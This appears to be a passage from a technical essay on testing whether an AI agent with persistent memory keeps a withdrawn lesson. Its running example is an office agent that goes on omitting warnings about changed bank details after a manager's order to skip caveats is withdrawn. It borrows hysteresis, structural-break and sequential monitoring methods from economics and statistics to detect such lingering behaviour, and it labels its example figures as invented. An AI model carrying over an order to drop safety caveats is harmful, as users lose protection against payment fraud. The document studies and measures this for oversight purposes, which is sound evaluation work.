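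Error reproduction is plausible, but the most direct evidence for it is weak. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou traced rules to their ancestors and flagged a rule as harmful if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower when they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But rules about hard tasks tend to descend from other rules about hard tasks, and all of them will look harmful because agents fail more often on those tasks. This is an example of Heckman's spurious state dependence. The study also doesn't report the number of rules in each group or a usable measure of uncertainty.

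The remedy is also limited, as its inventors acknowledge, because actions the agent takes under temporary advice still enter its records. If the office agent had used this design, no rule against caveats would have remained, but the next piece of advice could still have drawn on forty curt approvals.

### Files, tools and leftover copies

An altered file, such as the payment template without its warnings, can also put a deleted lesson back into memory. If nobody checks the template, the office agent will keep using it, and the software's records of that work can return the lesson to memory each time.

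In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this spread across summaries, saved tool outputs and reusable procedures. After they deleted, corrected or invalidated a source, six existing memory systems left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of the affected items available to the agent. Depending on the system and the kind of change, 92.4 to 99.7 percent of the agent's later actions in the test still used invalidated information.

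Some leftover copies matter for privacy but not for behavior. *Forget the Lineage* notes that deleted rows can remain in unused parts of a database, and that version 2.2.1 of the memory system mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Neither copy can influence the office agent unless the software can return it to the session context. An evaluator can ignore the unused database space but should check whether the agent can search the history table.

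### Why a failed deletion does not implicate the model

The models' weights stayed fixed in all of these experiments, and deleted information still came back. If an evaluator deletes a note and sees no improvement, records derived from the note could therefore explain the result without any change to the model. The evaluator would have reason to suspect the model only if the warnings were still missing when the agent had its baseline instructions, no memory and a clean copy of its files. Even then, the provider may have updated the model for unrelated reasons.

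### A deletion test that follows descendants

With access to the store and the files, the evaluator can run a test in six steps.

1. Copy the store and the files, and confirm with read-only probes in a fresh session that the agent still omits its warnings. If it doesn't, the later steps cannot show anything.
2. Prepare a twin that did the same tasks but never received the order. Its behavior is the target, because ordinary experience may have changed both agents.
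3. Delete only the original note, and run the probes again.
4. Remove the note's descendants one kind at a time, running the probes after each. Start with summaries and rules, continue with replies the agent wrote while any of these were in its context, and finish with files. Rewrite a summary from its remaining sources if it also contains unrelated material.
5. In another copy, delete the same amount of unrelated material, to see whether a smaller memory alone restores the warnings.
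6. Let the cleaned agent and the twin resume the same work until the software has summarized it at least once, then probe both. If warnings become rarer only in the cleaned agent, the evaluator has missed a descendant.

An agent can write deleted information back into memory while answering questions, so Saleh and colleagues separately measure whether the agent reveals deleted information, whether it saves the information again, and whether the information appears in a later session. They also found that a scoring program could record a failure when the model had given the correct secret in the wrong format. Similarly, a program that searches for "bank details" would miss a reply that warns of a new account number. The evaluator should therefore read some of the raw replies before accepting that a lesson has gone.

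Descendants can overlap, as two notes with the same lesson can, so the step at which the warnings return may not identify the cause. Inserting each kind of descendant separately into a clean copy shows which kinds can cause the behavior on their own.

### What the software has to log

The fourth step requires a record of which items were derived from which, and the software has to create that record when it writes each item. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, explains that a summary that drops details also destroys the links a later deletion would have to follow. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording the origin of each message so that deleting a message can also remove those derived from it. The office agent's software would need to log four kinds of event.

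| Event | What to log |
|---|---|
| The software writes a note, summary or rule | Its identifier, the identifiers and versions of everything in the context, and the model and prompt that wrote it |
| The agent replies or acts | The standing instructions and the identifiers of all retrieved records |
| The agent changes a file or tool | The session, the earlier version, and the records in context at the time |
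| Someone deletes or corrects a record | Its identifier and the time, but not its text |

The version of the writing prompt matters because a new prompt can change what counts as a preference even when the sources stay the same. *MemShift* (2026) includes the prompt version in a minimal log of this kind, along with the number of source events and the writer's identity. Identifiers have to outlast the records they refer to, or the first deletion will break the chain. The log must be stored where the agent cannot search, since the agent could otherwise use it to find older versions of its files.

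A complete log will still identify too many descendants, because it shows what was in the context, not what influenced the result. If the agent retrieved the note for 20 replies, and each of those replies for 20 others, up to 420 replies would count as descendants after two steps. Deleting them all is safe for the test, but the company would lose many replies that the note hadn't influenced. Even with a complete record of origins, Zhao, Dai and colleagues' proposed repair method restored only 22.4 percent of repair candidates after deletions in one benchmark and 5.1 percent in another.

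Without a log, replaying the agent's saved conversations with the order removed will not produce a clean store, because the order influenced many of the agent's saved replies. The agent would have to do the tasks again. If that is impractical, the operator can restore the store and files from a backup made before the order. This removes everything derived from the order, but also everything useful the agent has learned since.

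## Which economic tests for hysteresis work on AI agents?

Unemployment in Western Europe rose through the 1970s and early 1980s and then stayed high. In the UK it had never exceeded 3.3 percent between 1945 and 1970, but by 1986 it was about 12 percent. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, argued that high unemployment had partly sustained itself. In their account, employed workers bargain for wages that protect their own jobs, with little regard for people who have lost theirs. When a recession shrinks the workforce, the remaining workers bargain for a wage that keeps the smaller workforce employed, so the lost jobs don't come back.

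The office agent shows a similar pattern, since the manager has withdrawn the order to act fast but the warnings have not fully returned. Economists have tests for such lasting effects, but some use "hysteresis" to mean that shocks fade very slowly or never, while others mean that a system stays changed after an outside influence has risen and then returned to its starting value. Tests for slow fading work poorly on agents, but an experiment based on the second meaning works well.

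### Shocks that fade slowly or never

Economists often describe persistence with a first-order autoregressive equation:

yₜ − ȳ = φ(yₜ₋₁ − ȳ) + εₜ

Here yₜ is unemployment in year t, ȳ is its normal level, εₜ is a new shock, and φ is the fraction of last year's deviation that carries over. After k years, a fraction φᵏ of a shock remains. The tutorial *Autoregressive (AR) Models* gives the time it takes for half of a shock to disappear as

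half-life = ln 0.5 / ln φ

Blanchard and Summers used about a century of annual data to estimate φ at 0.93 for the UK and 0.90 for the US, which implies half-lives of 9.6 and 6.6 years. These half-lives are very uncertain because the standard error of φ was 0.04 in both countries. The British data are compatible with a φ of 0.85, at which a shock halves in about four years, and with a φ of 1, at which it never fades.

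A series with φ = 1 has a unit root. The equation becomes yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, which is a random walk, so the series adds up all past shocks and has no normal level to return to. In Blanchard and Summers' model, employment follows a random walk if workers lose their influence on wages as soon as they lose their jobs. Blanchard and Summers note that hysteresis strictly means a unit root, but they use the word for any φ close to 1.

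An agent that copies its own replies could behave the same way. The office agent in the earlier example copies its last curt reply 90 percent of the time, so φ is 0.9 and the effect halves in about seven replies. If the agent copied it every time, φ would be 1.

### An exporter that stays in the market

Cross (2014), in *Unemployment*, traces the word "hysteresis" to the physicist J. A. Ewing, who in 1881 described twisting magnetized wires one way and then back. The magnetization did not retrace its path. His procedure is closer to giving an agent an order and then withdrawing it than to waiting for random shocks to fade.

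*Complex Remanence vs. Simple Persistence* (Amable, Henry and colleagues) explains hysteresis in economics with a firm deciding whether to export. A higher exchange rate in this example makes exports more profitable, but entering a foreign market has costs the firm can't recover, such as setting up a distribution network. Because of these costs, the firm enters only when the rate rises to 40. Once it has paid them, it stays until the rate falls to 20.

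Suppose the exchange rate starts at 30 with the firm outside the market. If the rate rises to 80 and returns to 30, the firm ends up inside and will leave only if the rate drops by another 10. Amable and colleagues call this lasting shift remanence.

In this experiment, a unit-root process instead ends where it started, because a shock of +50 followed by a shock of −50 adds up to zero. Its shocks are permanent only if no later shock cancels them.

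Remanence is also limited to rates between 20 and 40, where the firm's position depends on the past. If the rate goes from 10 to 80 and back to 10, the firm ends up out of the market, because 10 is below its exit point.

An agent's memory software could easily work like the exporter. Suppose it stores a preference when someone gives a firm instruction and deletes it only when someone clearly contradicts it. The manager's order to skip caveats is firm enough to be stored. The normal instructions don't mention caveats, so going back to them doesn't contradict the stored preference, and it remains in memory.

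### Many exporters and selective memory

A large group of firms with different entry and exit points retains much more information about the past than a single firm, which retains very little because it can only be in the market or out of it. Cross calls this the Preisach model, after a 1935 model of magnetism.

Suppose the exchange rate starts at 0 with every firm outside the market. Firms are spread evenly over all combinations of entry and exit points between 0 and 100 in which the exit point is no higher than the entry point. When the rate rises to a peak M₁, every firm with an entry point up to M₁ enters. When it then falls to m₁, the firms with exit points at or above m₁ leave. A smaller rise to M₂ brings some of them back. Following the geometry that Amable and colleagues use, the share of firms in the market is

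share = [M₁² − (M₁ − m₁)² + (M₂ − m₁)² − (M₂ − m₂)² + …] / 100²

All the paths in the table end with an exchange rate of 50, but the share of firms exporting ranges from 25 to 50 percent.

| Path of the exchange rate | Firms exporting at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 → 50 | 25% |
| 0 → 70 → 50 | 45% |
| 0 → 70 → 40 → 60 → 50 | 43% |
| 0 → 70 → 40 → 60 → 50 → 75 → 50 | 50% |
| 0 → 75 → 50 | 50% |

The last two paths give the same result despite their different histories. The rise to 75 brings in every firm with an entry point up to 75, which removes the differences left by the swings between 40 and 70. Amable and colleagues call this wiping out. The economy's memory is therefore selective, in that a past peak matters only until the rate rises above it, which also erases the effects of the smaller swings that followed. In the same way, a past trough matters until the rate falls below it. Until then,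 even a small swing leaves a trace. In the table, the dip to 40 and partial recovery to 60 lower the final share from 45 to 43 percent.

The speed of a change also doesn't matter in the model, so a rise to 70 has the same effect whether it takes a week or a year. Cross lists this among the assumptions that may not hold in a real economy.

### Why unit-root tests miss remanence

Amable and colleagues tested whether data from such an economy would appear to have a unit root. They simulated 2,000 series of 100 observations, equivalent to 25 years of quarterly data. When the exchange rate varied randomly around a fixed average, the standard Dickey-Fuller test rejected a unit root in 77 percent of the export series. A method that analyzes exports and the exchange rate together classified both as stationary (having no unit root) in 68 percent of cases.

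All of these simulated economies had remanence, so an analyst who took a unit root as the sign of hysteresis would have missed the hysteresis in at least two-thirds of them.

Unit-root tests miss remanence because they use only the output, in this case exports. They measure how closely exports follow their own recent past, and they treat all shocks alike. With remanence, a peak in the exchange rate ten years ago can affect exports more than last year's rate. To detect this, an analyst has to relate exports to the past peaks and troughs of the exchange rate.

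Cross reports what he calls preliminary evidence that British unemployment from 1959 to 1996 had a stable long-run relationship with the level of unemployment benefits and with indices built from past peaks and troughs in the exchange rate, interest rates and oil prices. Economic data contain few peaks and troughs, and economists rarely know the points at which firms enter and leave. In *Testing for Hysteresis against Nonlinear Alternatives*, Hughes Hallett and Piscitelli observe that many studies have proposed hysteresis but few have established it in data, because economists lacked an effective test.

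### Unit-root tests on an agent's scores

Even an evaluator interested only in slow fading would have trouble using a unit-root test on an agent, partly because most scores have limits. The share of replies that mention changed bank details can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, but a random walk eventually leaves any fixed range. A random walk that moved by about 5 points in each round of probes would have a standard deviation of 50 points after 100 rounds.

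The same objection applies to unemployment. QuantEcon's *A Linear Model of Unemployment* simulates random walks with monthly changes as large as those in the US data. The simulated rates soon leave the range of roughly 3 to 11 percent in which US unemployment stayed from 1948 to 2019, and some become negative. An evaluator could convert the agent's share of warnings into log odds, which have no limits. But a random walk in log odds would eventually have the agent warn almost always or almost never, which is implausible for most agents.

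A bounded score could still behave like a random walk for a while, so the length of the series matters too. *Hysteresis versus Persistence in Unemployment* (Leslie, Wharton and Pu, 1995) uses simulated data to show that a series can appear to have a unit root when it in fact returns to a steady trend. The standard test often lacks the power to tell the difference. If φ is 0.9, the effect halves in about seven rounds, but by a rough calculation an evaluator would need more than a hundred rounds of probes for an even chance of rejecting a unit root. A test of the office agent might have only ten or twenty rounds.

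Noisy scores cause the opposite error. Suppose the agent's true share of warnings varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and a φ of 0.95. If the evaluator samples only 25 replies in each round, sampling error adds about another 10 points. The estimated φ then falls to about

0.95 × 10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.475

The apparent half-life falls from 13.5 rounds to less than one, so an effect that lasts for months could seem to vanish immediately. Sampling more replies from each snapshot would reduce this error but would not lengthen the series.

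The choice of time unit also affects the result. QuantEcon estimates φ as 0.99 from monthly US unemployment, which is almost a random walk. Over twelve months, this implies an annual φ of 0.89 (0.99 to the twelfth power), and the estimate from annual data is also clearly below 1. For agents, interactions are usually a better unit than days, because an idle agent adds no records. If φ is 0.99 per interaction, the effect halves after 69 interactions, which takes about ten days for an agent with 50 interactions a week and 14 weeks for an agent with five.

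Finally, a few sudden changes can look like slow fading. Blanchard and Summers noticed that much of the persistence in their data came from rare shifts in the level around which unemployment fluctuated. *Unemployment Persistence* similarly found little persistence in most of the 17 countries it studied after removing these shifts. The econometrician Pierre Perron showed more generally that sudden shifts can look like unit roots. An agent's behavior could easily shift this way when its software writes a new summary.

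Blanchard and Summers could not tell whether high unemployment or something else had caused the shifts. An evaluator can answer the equivalent question for an agent by comparing it with a copy that never received the order.

### When a half-life is still useful

The half-life is still useful for describing what happens after an order is removed, because the evaluator knows when the order ended and can measure what follows. Suppose the office agent's share of warnings is 35 points below baseline at removal, 25 points below after 50 tasks, and 18 points below after 100. The gap is halving about every 100 tasks. The manager learns much more from this than from hearing that a unit-root test was inconclusive.

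The formula assumes that the same fraction of the effect disappears in each period. Barman and colleagues' results on competing records suggest that this may be wrong for similarity search, where retention fell roughly as a power of time. With their exponent of 0.44, retention halves each time a record becomes nearly five times as old. If it halves between days 10 and 48, it will not halve again until about day 233. An evaluator who assumed that every halving takes as long as the first would expect the effect to disappear far too soon.

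The residue might also level off above zero, for example at 15 points. A half-life that assumes the residue decays to zero would then be wrong, so the evaluator should plot several measurements of the residue before reporting a half-life.

### Raising and lowering an instruction

An input-loop test raises an input in steps, lowers it through the same steps, and compares the output at matching input values. Evaluators can run this test on an AI agent because they can control its instructions. Economists rarely can, because they can't set a country's exchange rate to 80 and then return it to 30. Amable and colleagues point out that remanence strictly concerns an input that someone controls, while real exchange rates vary at random.

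For the office agent, the evaluator could write five standing instructions that give increasing priority to speed. The agent works through the instructions in rising order and then in falling order, doing 20 ordinary tasks under each one. After each stage, the evaluator takes a snapshot and runs the invoice probes in a fresh session under the current instruction. Another copy of the agent does the same tasks with memory switched off. The results in the table are invented and show the percentage of replies that mention the changed bank details.

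| Strength | Standing instruction | Memory on, rising | Memory on, falling | Memory off, rising | Memory off, falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal instructions | 80 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | Keep replies fairly short | 75 | 38 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | Keep replies short and give only important caveats | 62 | 31 | 66 | 65 |
| 3 | Put speed first and avoid most caveats | 40 | 25 | 50 | 51 |
| 4 | Act fast, skip caveats | 20 | 20 | 38 | 38 |

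With memory on, the agent gives far fewer warnings on the way down than it gave under the same instructions on the way up. If the evaluator plots the results against the strength of the instruction, the two paths form a loop. The area between them, divided by the range of strengths, gives the average gap:

[(35 + 37)/2 + (37 + 31)/2 + (31 + 15)/2 + (15 + 0)/2] / 4 ≈ 25 points

The hysteresis ratio that Tallam reports uses only the two ends of such a loop. Here it would be 35/60, or 0.58.

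With memory off, the two paths should be the same apart from random variation, because the model keeps nothing between calls. These runs mainly check the test itself. If they also formed a loop, the evaluator would suspect an altered file, such as the payment template, or a change to the model.

The evaluator also needs a third copy that has memory but works under the normal instructions throughout. The falling measurements come later than the rising ones, so the ordinary growth of the agent's memory could cause a gap between them. Suppose this copy gives warnings in 80 percent of replies at the start and 76 percent at the end. Then ordinary work accounts for 4 points of the 35-point gap at strength 0, and the stronger instructions account for the other 31.

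As with any test of stored change, the evaluator should repeat the whole sequence from a clean start. Even if the loop appears every time, the evaluator still needs the matched-text comparison to tell whether a stored lesson or a retrieval artifact caused it.

### Separating a lasting effect from a delay

A loop can also appear because an agent responds slowly. Suppose that after each task, the agent's behavior moves 20 percent of the way toward the level that suits the current instruction. If the evaluator changes the instruction's strength after every task, the agent will lag behind, and the rising and falling paths will separate. If the evaluator waits for 20 tasks at each strength, only about 1 percent of the gap will remain, and the loop will almost disappear.

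The evaluator should therefore run the test at two speeds, perhaps 20 and 80 tasks at each strength. A loop that shrinks greatly in the slower test suggests the effect is fading. One that stays the same size suggests remanence, at least over that number of tasks. If the loop grows, the agent may be accumulating evidence for the preference, for example through a summary that counts how often the manager has asked for speed.

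### Finding the strength that leaves a trace

The evaluator can learn more by varying how strong the instruction gets before it returns to normal. One copy of the agent goes up to strength 1 and back, another goes up to strength 2 and back, and so on. Suppose the copies that went up to strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 end with warnings in 80, 79, 52 and 45 percent of replies. Strengths 1 and 2 have almost no lasting effect, while strength 3 has a large one. The threshold between strengths 2 and 3 is probably where the memory software starts storing the instruction as a preference.

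This pattern is also evidence against a linear effect. If the residue were proportional to the strength of the instruction, strength 2 would leave about 17 points, half of the 35 left by strength 4, but it left only 1. The threshold may be the most useful result for the company, because managers could safely ask for shorter replies during a busy week but would need to check the agent's notes after telling it to avoid caveats.

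### Testing whether a later instruction erases the effect

In the Preisach model, a large enough later swing removes the effect of an earlier one. The evaluator can test this by giving the agent an opposing instruction, such as "explain every doubt before approving a payment", for 20 tasks and then restoring the normal instructions.

A return to warnings in 80 percent of replies doesn't prove that the instruction to act fast has stopped affecting the agent. The cautious instruction may have left a lasting effect of its own that cancels the earlier one on these probes. To check, the evaluator needs a copy that received only the cautious instruction. Suppose that copy ends with warnings in 88 percent of replies. If the copy told first to act fast and then to be cautious also ends near 88 percent, the later instruction has erased the effect of the earlier one on these probes. If it ends at 80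 percent, the instruction to act fast is still having an effect, even though the agent appears to be back to normal.

Repeating the test with milder instructions would show how strong a correction has to be. A note such as "please remember to be careful" might have no effect, just as a small fall in the exchange rate doesn't drive an exporter out of the market.

In the Preisach model, wiping out removes the earlier history completely, but an agent's memory store may still hold the old preference. Erasure in this test therefore means only that the old record no longer affects the probe results.

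The model also predicts that repeating the same swing will have no further effect. If the exchange rate rises to 70 a second time without any larger swing in between, the same firms enter and leave as before. An agent might instead collect more curt replies in each cycle. If the office agent's residue is 20 points after one cycle, 31 after two and 38 after three, the effect is accumulating, and the Preisach model describes the agent poorly.

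*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) shows both patterns in simulated devices that receive a repeating input. An ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past current, retraces the same loop in every cycle. The loop of a more complex device based on it shifts and changes shape over time. In the paper, the fixed loop counts as memory and the moving loop as memory with adaptation. The shape of a loop, according to the paper, is not a simple measure of how much past information a system keeps. Evaluators should be equally careful with loop area, because one strongly worded note could produce a larger loop than a hundred weak ones.

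### Loops that researchers have reported

Three recent studies report hysteresis loops in agents or simulated agents. None raised and lowered an instruction to an agent that writes its own notes. In each study, the design of the system explains most or all of the loop.

In the most relevant experiment, Wu and Huang (2026, *CrystalMem*) varied the storage space available to an agent's memory. They cut it from 100 percent to 75, 50 and 25 percent, then restored it in the same steps. At all seven stages, they measured the agent's performance on tasks that included long conversations, household simulations and web navigation. With a quarter of the space, a system that deleted the least recently used records kept about 59 percent of its original performance. When all the space was restored, that system and three other existing designs recovered to between 71 and 89 percent of their original performance.

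Wu and Huang also ran an agent with unlimited storage on the same stream of tasks, which serves as a control, like a copy under constant instructions. It ended with an average score of 58.8, close to the other agents' scores of about 58 before the cut. The agent that deleted its least recently used records ended at 40.5. The passage of time therefore explains almost none of the loss.

The loop is real, but it is what anyone would expect from deletion. An agent that throws away notes to save space doesn't get them back when the space returns. Wu and Huang prove a version of this for any system that either keeps a record whole or deletes it:

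expected shortfall ≥ Σ uₑ(1 − pₑ)

Here uₑ is the usefulness of a deleted record e, and pₑ is the highest chance that the agent will encounter the same information again. The experiment measures how large the loss is in practice. The estimates of the minimum loss are approximate, since the measured loss exceeded the estimate in only two-thirds of 245 comparisons.

Wu and Huang's own system, CrystalMem, compresses records instead of deleting them, rebuilds them when space returns, and checks each rebuilt record against facts saved earlier. It recovered to 98 percent of its original performance. When they prevented it from rebuilding records, it fell short by an average of 6.5 points, about as much as the best system that only keeps or deletes records. This is good evidence that rebuilding closes the hysteresis loop. But the experiment concerns knowledge that an agent loses, while the question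 about the office agent is whether it has kept something it should no longer follow.

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a language model a simulated emotional state. Software outside the model scored the emotional tone of each turn, updated the state, and described it to the model in the next prompt. The rule for updating the state included momentum:

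uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ + (1 − μ)(âₜ − aₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here aₜ is the current state, âₜ is the tone of the latest turn, uₜ is the speed at which the state is changing, and μ sets the momentum. In a 25-turn conversation, the user became hostile at turn 6 and friendly again at turn 14. Subaharan measured the area between the fall in mood and its recovery. The area was 0 without a stored state, 4.36 with a state but no momentum, 6.85 with μ = 0.8, and 21.19 with μ = 0.95.

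The designer wrote this hysteresis into the update rule, so the result does not show that language models develop it from experience. Subaharan says the zero for the agent without a stored state holds "by construction". The areas also barely varied across five runs with different random seeds, which suggests they came mainly from the equations and the fixed script.

The area is hard to interpret because Subaharan compared the fall and recovery at different times instead of at equal levels of hostility. When μ is 0, the rule reduces to aₜ₊₁ = âₜ, so the stored state contains nothing older than the previous turn, yet the area is still 4.36. An input-loop test would have raised and lowered the user's hostility in matching steps and compared the agent's replies at each level.

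*When Regulation Has Memory* (Ziegler, 2026) compared responses at matching values of a controlled input. The agent is a numerical simulation with no language model, and a controller regulates its uncertainty toward a target. The target rises from 0.15 to 0.45, then returns to 0.15 without a reset. In 30 matched pairs of runs, the strength of the controller's response at a given target depended on whether the target was rising or falling.

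This is a sound way to run an input loop, but here too the memory is built in, because at each step the controller adds a small multiple of the current error to its previous response, so past errors accumulate. The loop could also come mostly from the controller lagging behind the target. With a steady error of 0.1, and ignoring other influences, the response would take 5,000 steps to change by 0.1, which is a third of the time the target spends rising. Ziegler's further tests varied the disturbance level and the starting response but kept the run length the same. Running the cycle more slowly would show how much of the loop remains when the controller has time to catch up.

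Some writers use "hysteresis" for something that needs no loop. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by McCants to treat it as an agent's resistance to change, with a low value as a warning that the agent is drifting. The proposed index is the average distance between the agent's states after it receives the same probe at two different times. Read literally, this formula contradicts the proposed interpretation, because a stable agent's states stay close together and so produce a low value. An evaluator who reads that an agent has "high hysteresis" should therefore check what the researchers varied and whether they returned it to its starting value.

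## Which structural-break tests work on AI agents?

An input-loop test requires an evaluator who can strengthen and weaken an instruction at will. Often the evaluator has only a series of scores and wants to know whether the agent's behavior changed at some point in the series. Economists call a change in the parameters that generate a series a structural break. For the office agent, the most important parameter is its average score on the invoice probes.

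### A break on a known date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the simplest test in 1960. The analyst fits one model to the whole series, then separate models to the data before and after the date, and measures how much the separate models reduce the error:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the single model, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate ones. Each model has k parameters, and n is the number of observations.

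Suppose the evaluator runs one invoice probe in each of 40 baseline sessions and 40 follow-up sessions, and scores each reply from 0 for no warning to 1 for a complete one. The model here is just an average, so k is 1. Around the average of all 80 scores, the squared errors add up to 12.0. Around the two separate averages, they add up to 4.5 and 4.7. Then

F = (12.0 − 9.2) / (9.2 / 78) ≈ 23.7

If the average had not changed, F would exceed 4.0 about 5 percent of the time and would exceed 23.7 less than once in 100,000 tests. With one average on each side of the break, this test is equivalent to the ordinary t-test for two means, because F is the square of t. The figures also imply that the average changed by 0.37, which the evaluator should report too, because with enough sessions even a trivial change produces a large F.

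The test assumes that the errors are independent and equally variable in both periods. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, prefers the Wald version, which lets the variances differ. For two averages m₁ and m₂ with variances v₁ and v₂, it is

W = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

W is also 23.7 here because the two groups are the same size. The versions give different values when one period is both shorter and noisier than the other.

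### Baseline against follow-up

The example compares baseline with follow-up because a residue is a difference from baseline. Using the obvious break date, the day of removal, would compare the intervention with the follow-up, which tests only whether withdrawing the order made a difference. The table gives invented average scores for three agents.

| Agent | Baseline | Intervention | Follow-up | Change at removal | Residue |
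|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers fully | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Recovers partly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Never recovers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |

A test at the removal date would find the largest break in the scores of an agent that recovers fully and no break in those of an agent that never recovers, even though the company should worry most about the agent that never recovers.

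### Searching for the date

A deployment log may contain no removal date. The software may have saved a harmful note that nobody noticed, and the company knows only that warnings have become rarer. Richard Quandt, another economist, suggested in 1960 that the analyst compute the statistic at every plausible date and keep the largest value:

sup F = the largest F(T₁) for T₁ between 0.15n and 0.85n

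*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) extended this approach to a wide class of models. The usual search leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the series because a break there would leave too few observations on one side.

The largest F value across many candidate break dates will usually exceed the F value at one date chosen in advance, so the evaluator needs a higher critical value. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the 5 percent critical values for one parameter in a large sample as 3.84 for a known date and 8.85 for a searched one. By a rough calculation, an evaluator who searched a long log but still used 3.84 would find a break in about 40 percent of agents that had not changed. Standard theory cannot provide the higher value because it requires every parameter in the model to exist whether or not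 a break occurred, and the break date exists only if one did.

Zivot also ran the tests on simulated regressions with 200 observations.

| What happens in the series | F at observation 100 | F at observation 50 | Largest F | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 142 |
| The average shifts after observation 100 | 377 | 13.0 | 377 | 101 |
| The noise halves after observation 100 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 142 |
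| The slope drifts a little at every step | 80.1 | 4.1 | 113 | 77 |

The search returns a date even for the series in which nothing changes, so the date means little unless the statistic passes its critical value. Testing the wrong date also weakens the evidence for a real shift, with F falling from 377 at the true date to 13 at a date 50 observations too early. An evaluator of the office agent could test the wrong date if the software wrote its summary of the fast fortnight a week after removal.

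The critical values are reliable only in large samples. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth with seven parameters on about 50 years of quarterly data. The standard tables gave a p-value of 0.008, apparently strong evidence of a break. When he instead calculated the p-value from simulated data with no break, keeping the explanatory variables as they were, it was 0.106. In a corrigendum, Andrews (2003) also found that the older tables' critical values for eight parameters were too small. A nominal 5 percent test with 15 percent trimming rejected 8.4 percent of the time.

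Hansen's lectures also give a formula for the uncertainty of the date. For a single average it reduces to

estimated date ± c × (variance / change²)

where c is 11.0 for 95 percent confidence. With the variance and the change of 0.37 from the worked example, the interval is about nine sessions either way. If the change were half as large, the interval would be four times as wide, or 37 sessions either way. Even these intervals may be too narrow, since the method tends to understate the uncertainty when breaks are small or moderate. For the break in US growth, it gave a 90 percent interval from 1979 to 1982, while a more cautious method gave one from 1981 to 2011.

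The trimming is also a problem for a company that wants to catch a recent change, because in a log of 200 sessions, the search cannot place a break in the last 30. Hansen describes a test that Andrews designed for this situation. The analyst computes a statistic for the last few observations, say 12, and then for every earlier run of 12. If only 2 percent of the earlier runs are at least as unusual as the latest one, the p-value is 0.02.

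### Several breaks

The office agent's history should contain at least two breaks, one when the manager gives the order and one at removal. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, survey the methods for such cases, most of which build on work by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. Their model lets some coefficients change at m dates and keeps others fixed throughout:

yₜ = xₜ′β + zₜ′δⱼ + uₜ, in regime j = 1, …, m + 1

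Here yₜ is the score, xₜ contains variables whose effects β stay the same, zₜ contains those whose effects δⱼ differ between regimes, and uₜ is the error. For the office agent, xₜ could be the difficulty of each invoice, and δⱼ the agent's general level of caution in each regime. The analyst chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared error.

Bai and Perron's algorithm finds the best break dates without trying every combination, which would take too long. A log of 200 sessions has about 2.5 billion possible sets of five break dates but at most 20,100 possible segments. The algorithm computes the error of each segment once, then finds the combination of segments with the lowest total error.

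A test for a single break can miss both breaks when there are two, especially if behavior after the second resembles behavior before the first. If the agent scores 0.80, 0.20 and 0.80 over three equal periods, the best single break accounts for only a quarter of the variation that two breaks explain. Some tests lose power as the shift grows, because they estimate the noise from a model without breaks and so count the shift as noise. Casini and Perron recommend a "double maximum" test, which tests for one break, two breaks and so on, up to a limit such as five, and takes the largest statistic. Its power is nearly as high as that of a test that uses the correct number of breaks. The analyst can then add breaks one at a time until another no longer significantly improves the fit. That procedure is not a good first step, because it sometimes stops too early.

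### Cumulative sums

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, tracks how far each new score falls from what the earlier scores predicted. For a simple average,

Cₜ = (1/σ) Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = (yⱼ − average of earlier scores) / √(1 + 1/(j − 1))

The square root accounts for the uncertainty of an average based on few scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the wⱼ. If behavior is stable, the sum wanders around zero. If the agent's average drops from 0.80 to 0.43 after 40 sessions, the sum starts to fall steeply. The fall then slows because the low scores enter the average used as the prediction. After 40 sessions at the new level, that average is about 0.62, and a typical score is half as far below it as at first.

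The CUSUM plot is easy to read, but Zivot notes that the test detects little besides changes in the average and that other tests have more power. If an agent began to alternate between giving complete warnings and giving none, its average could stay the same and the test could miss the change. A version that adds up squared errors would detect it. When the full series has already been collected, Casini and Perron favor tests that model the break explicitly in their survey.

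### Checking after every session

An evaluator who watches a live agent doesn't have a finished series. Repeating an ordinary test after each session brings back the problem of searching over dates, since every check is another chance for a false alarm. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, frames monitoring as the choice of an alarm time:

τ = the first t at which Wₜ > b

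Wₜ is a statistic computed from all the scores so far, and the evaluator sets the threshold b to limit false alarms.

Repeating a test without adjusting its threshold can produce many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tracked the gap between a language model's grades and fixed human grades, and ran a standard test on a rolling window after every observation. This procedure raised an alarm in 75 percent of the streams with no change. In 16 of 60 streams with a change, it raised the alarm before the change happened.

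E-values let an evaluator check for change as often as they like while limiting the chance of a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) defines an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value, given everything observed so far, is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payoff from betting one dollar against the claim of no change. The evaluator multiplies successive e-values together, which is like reinvesting all the money each time. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less.

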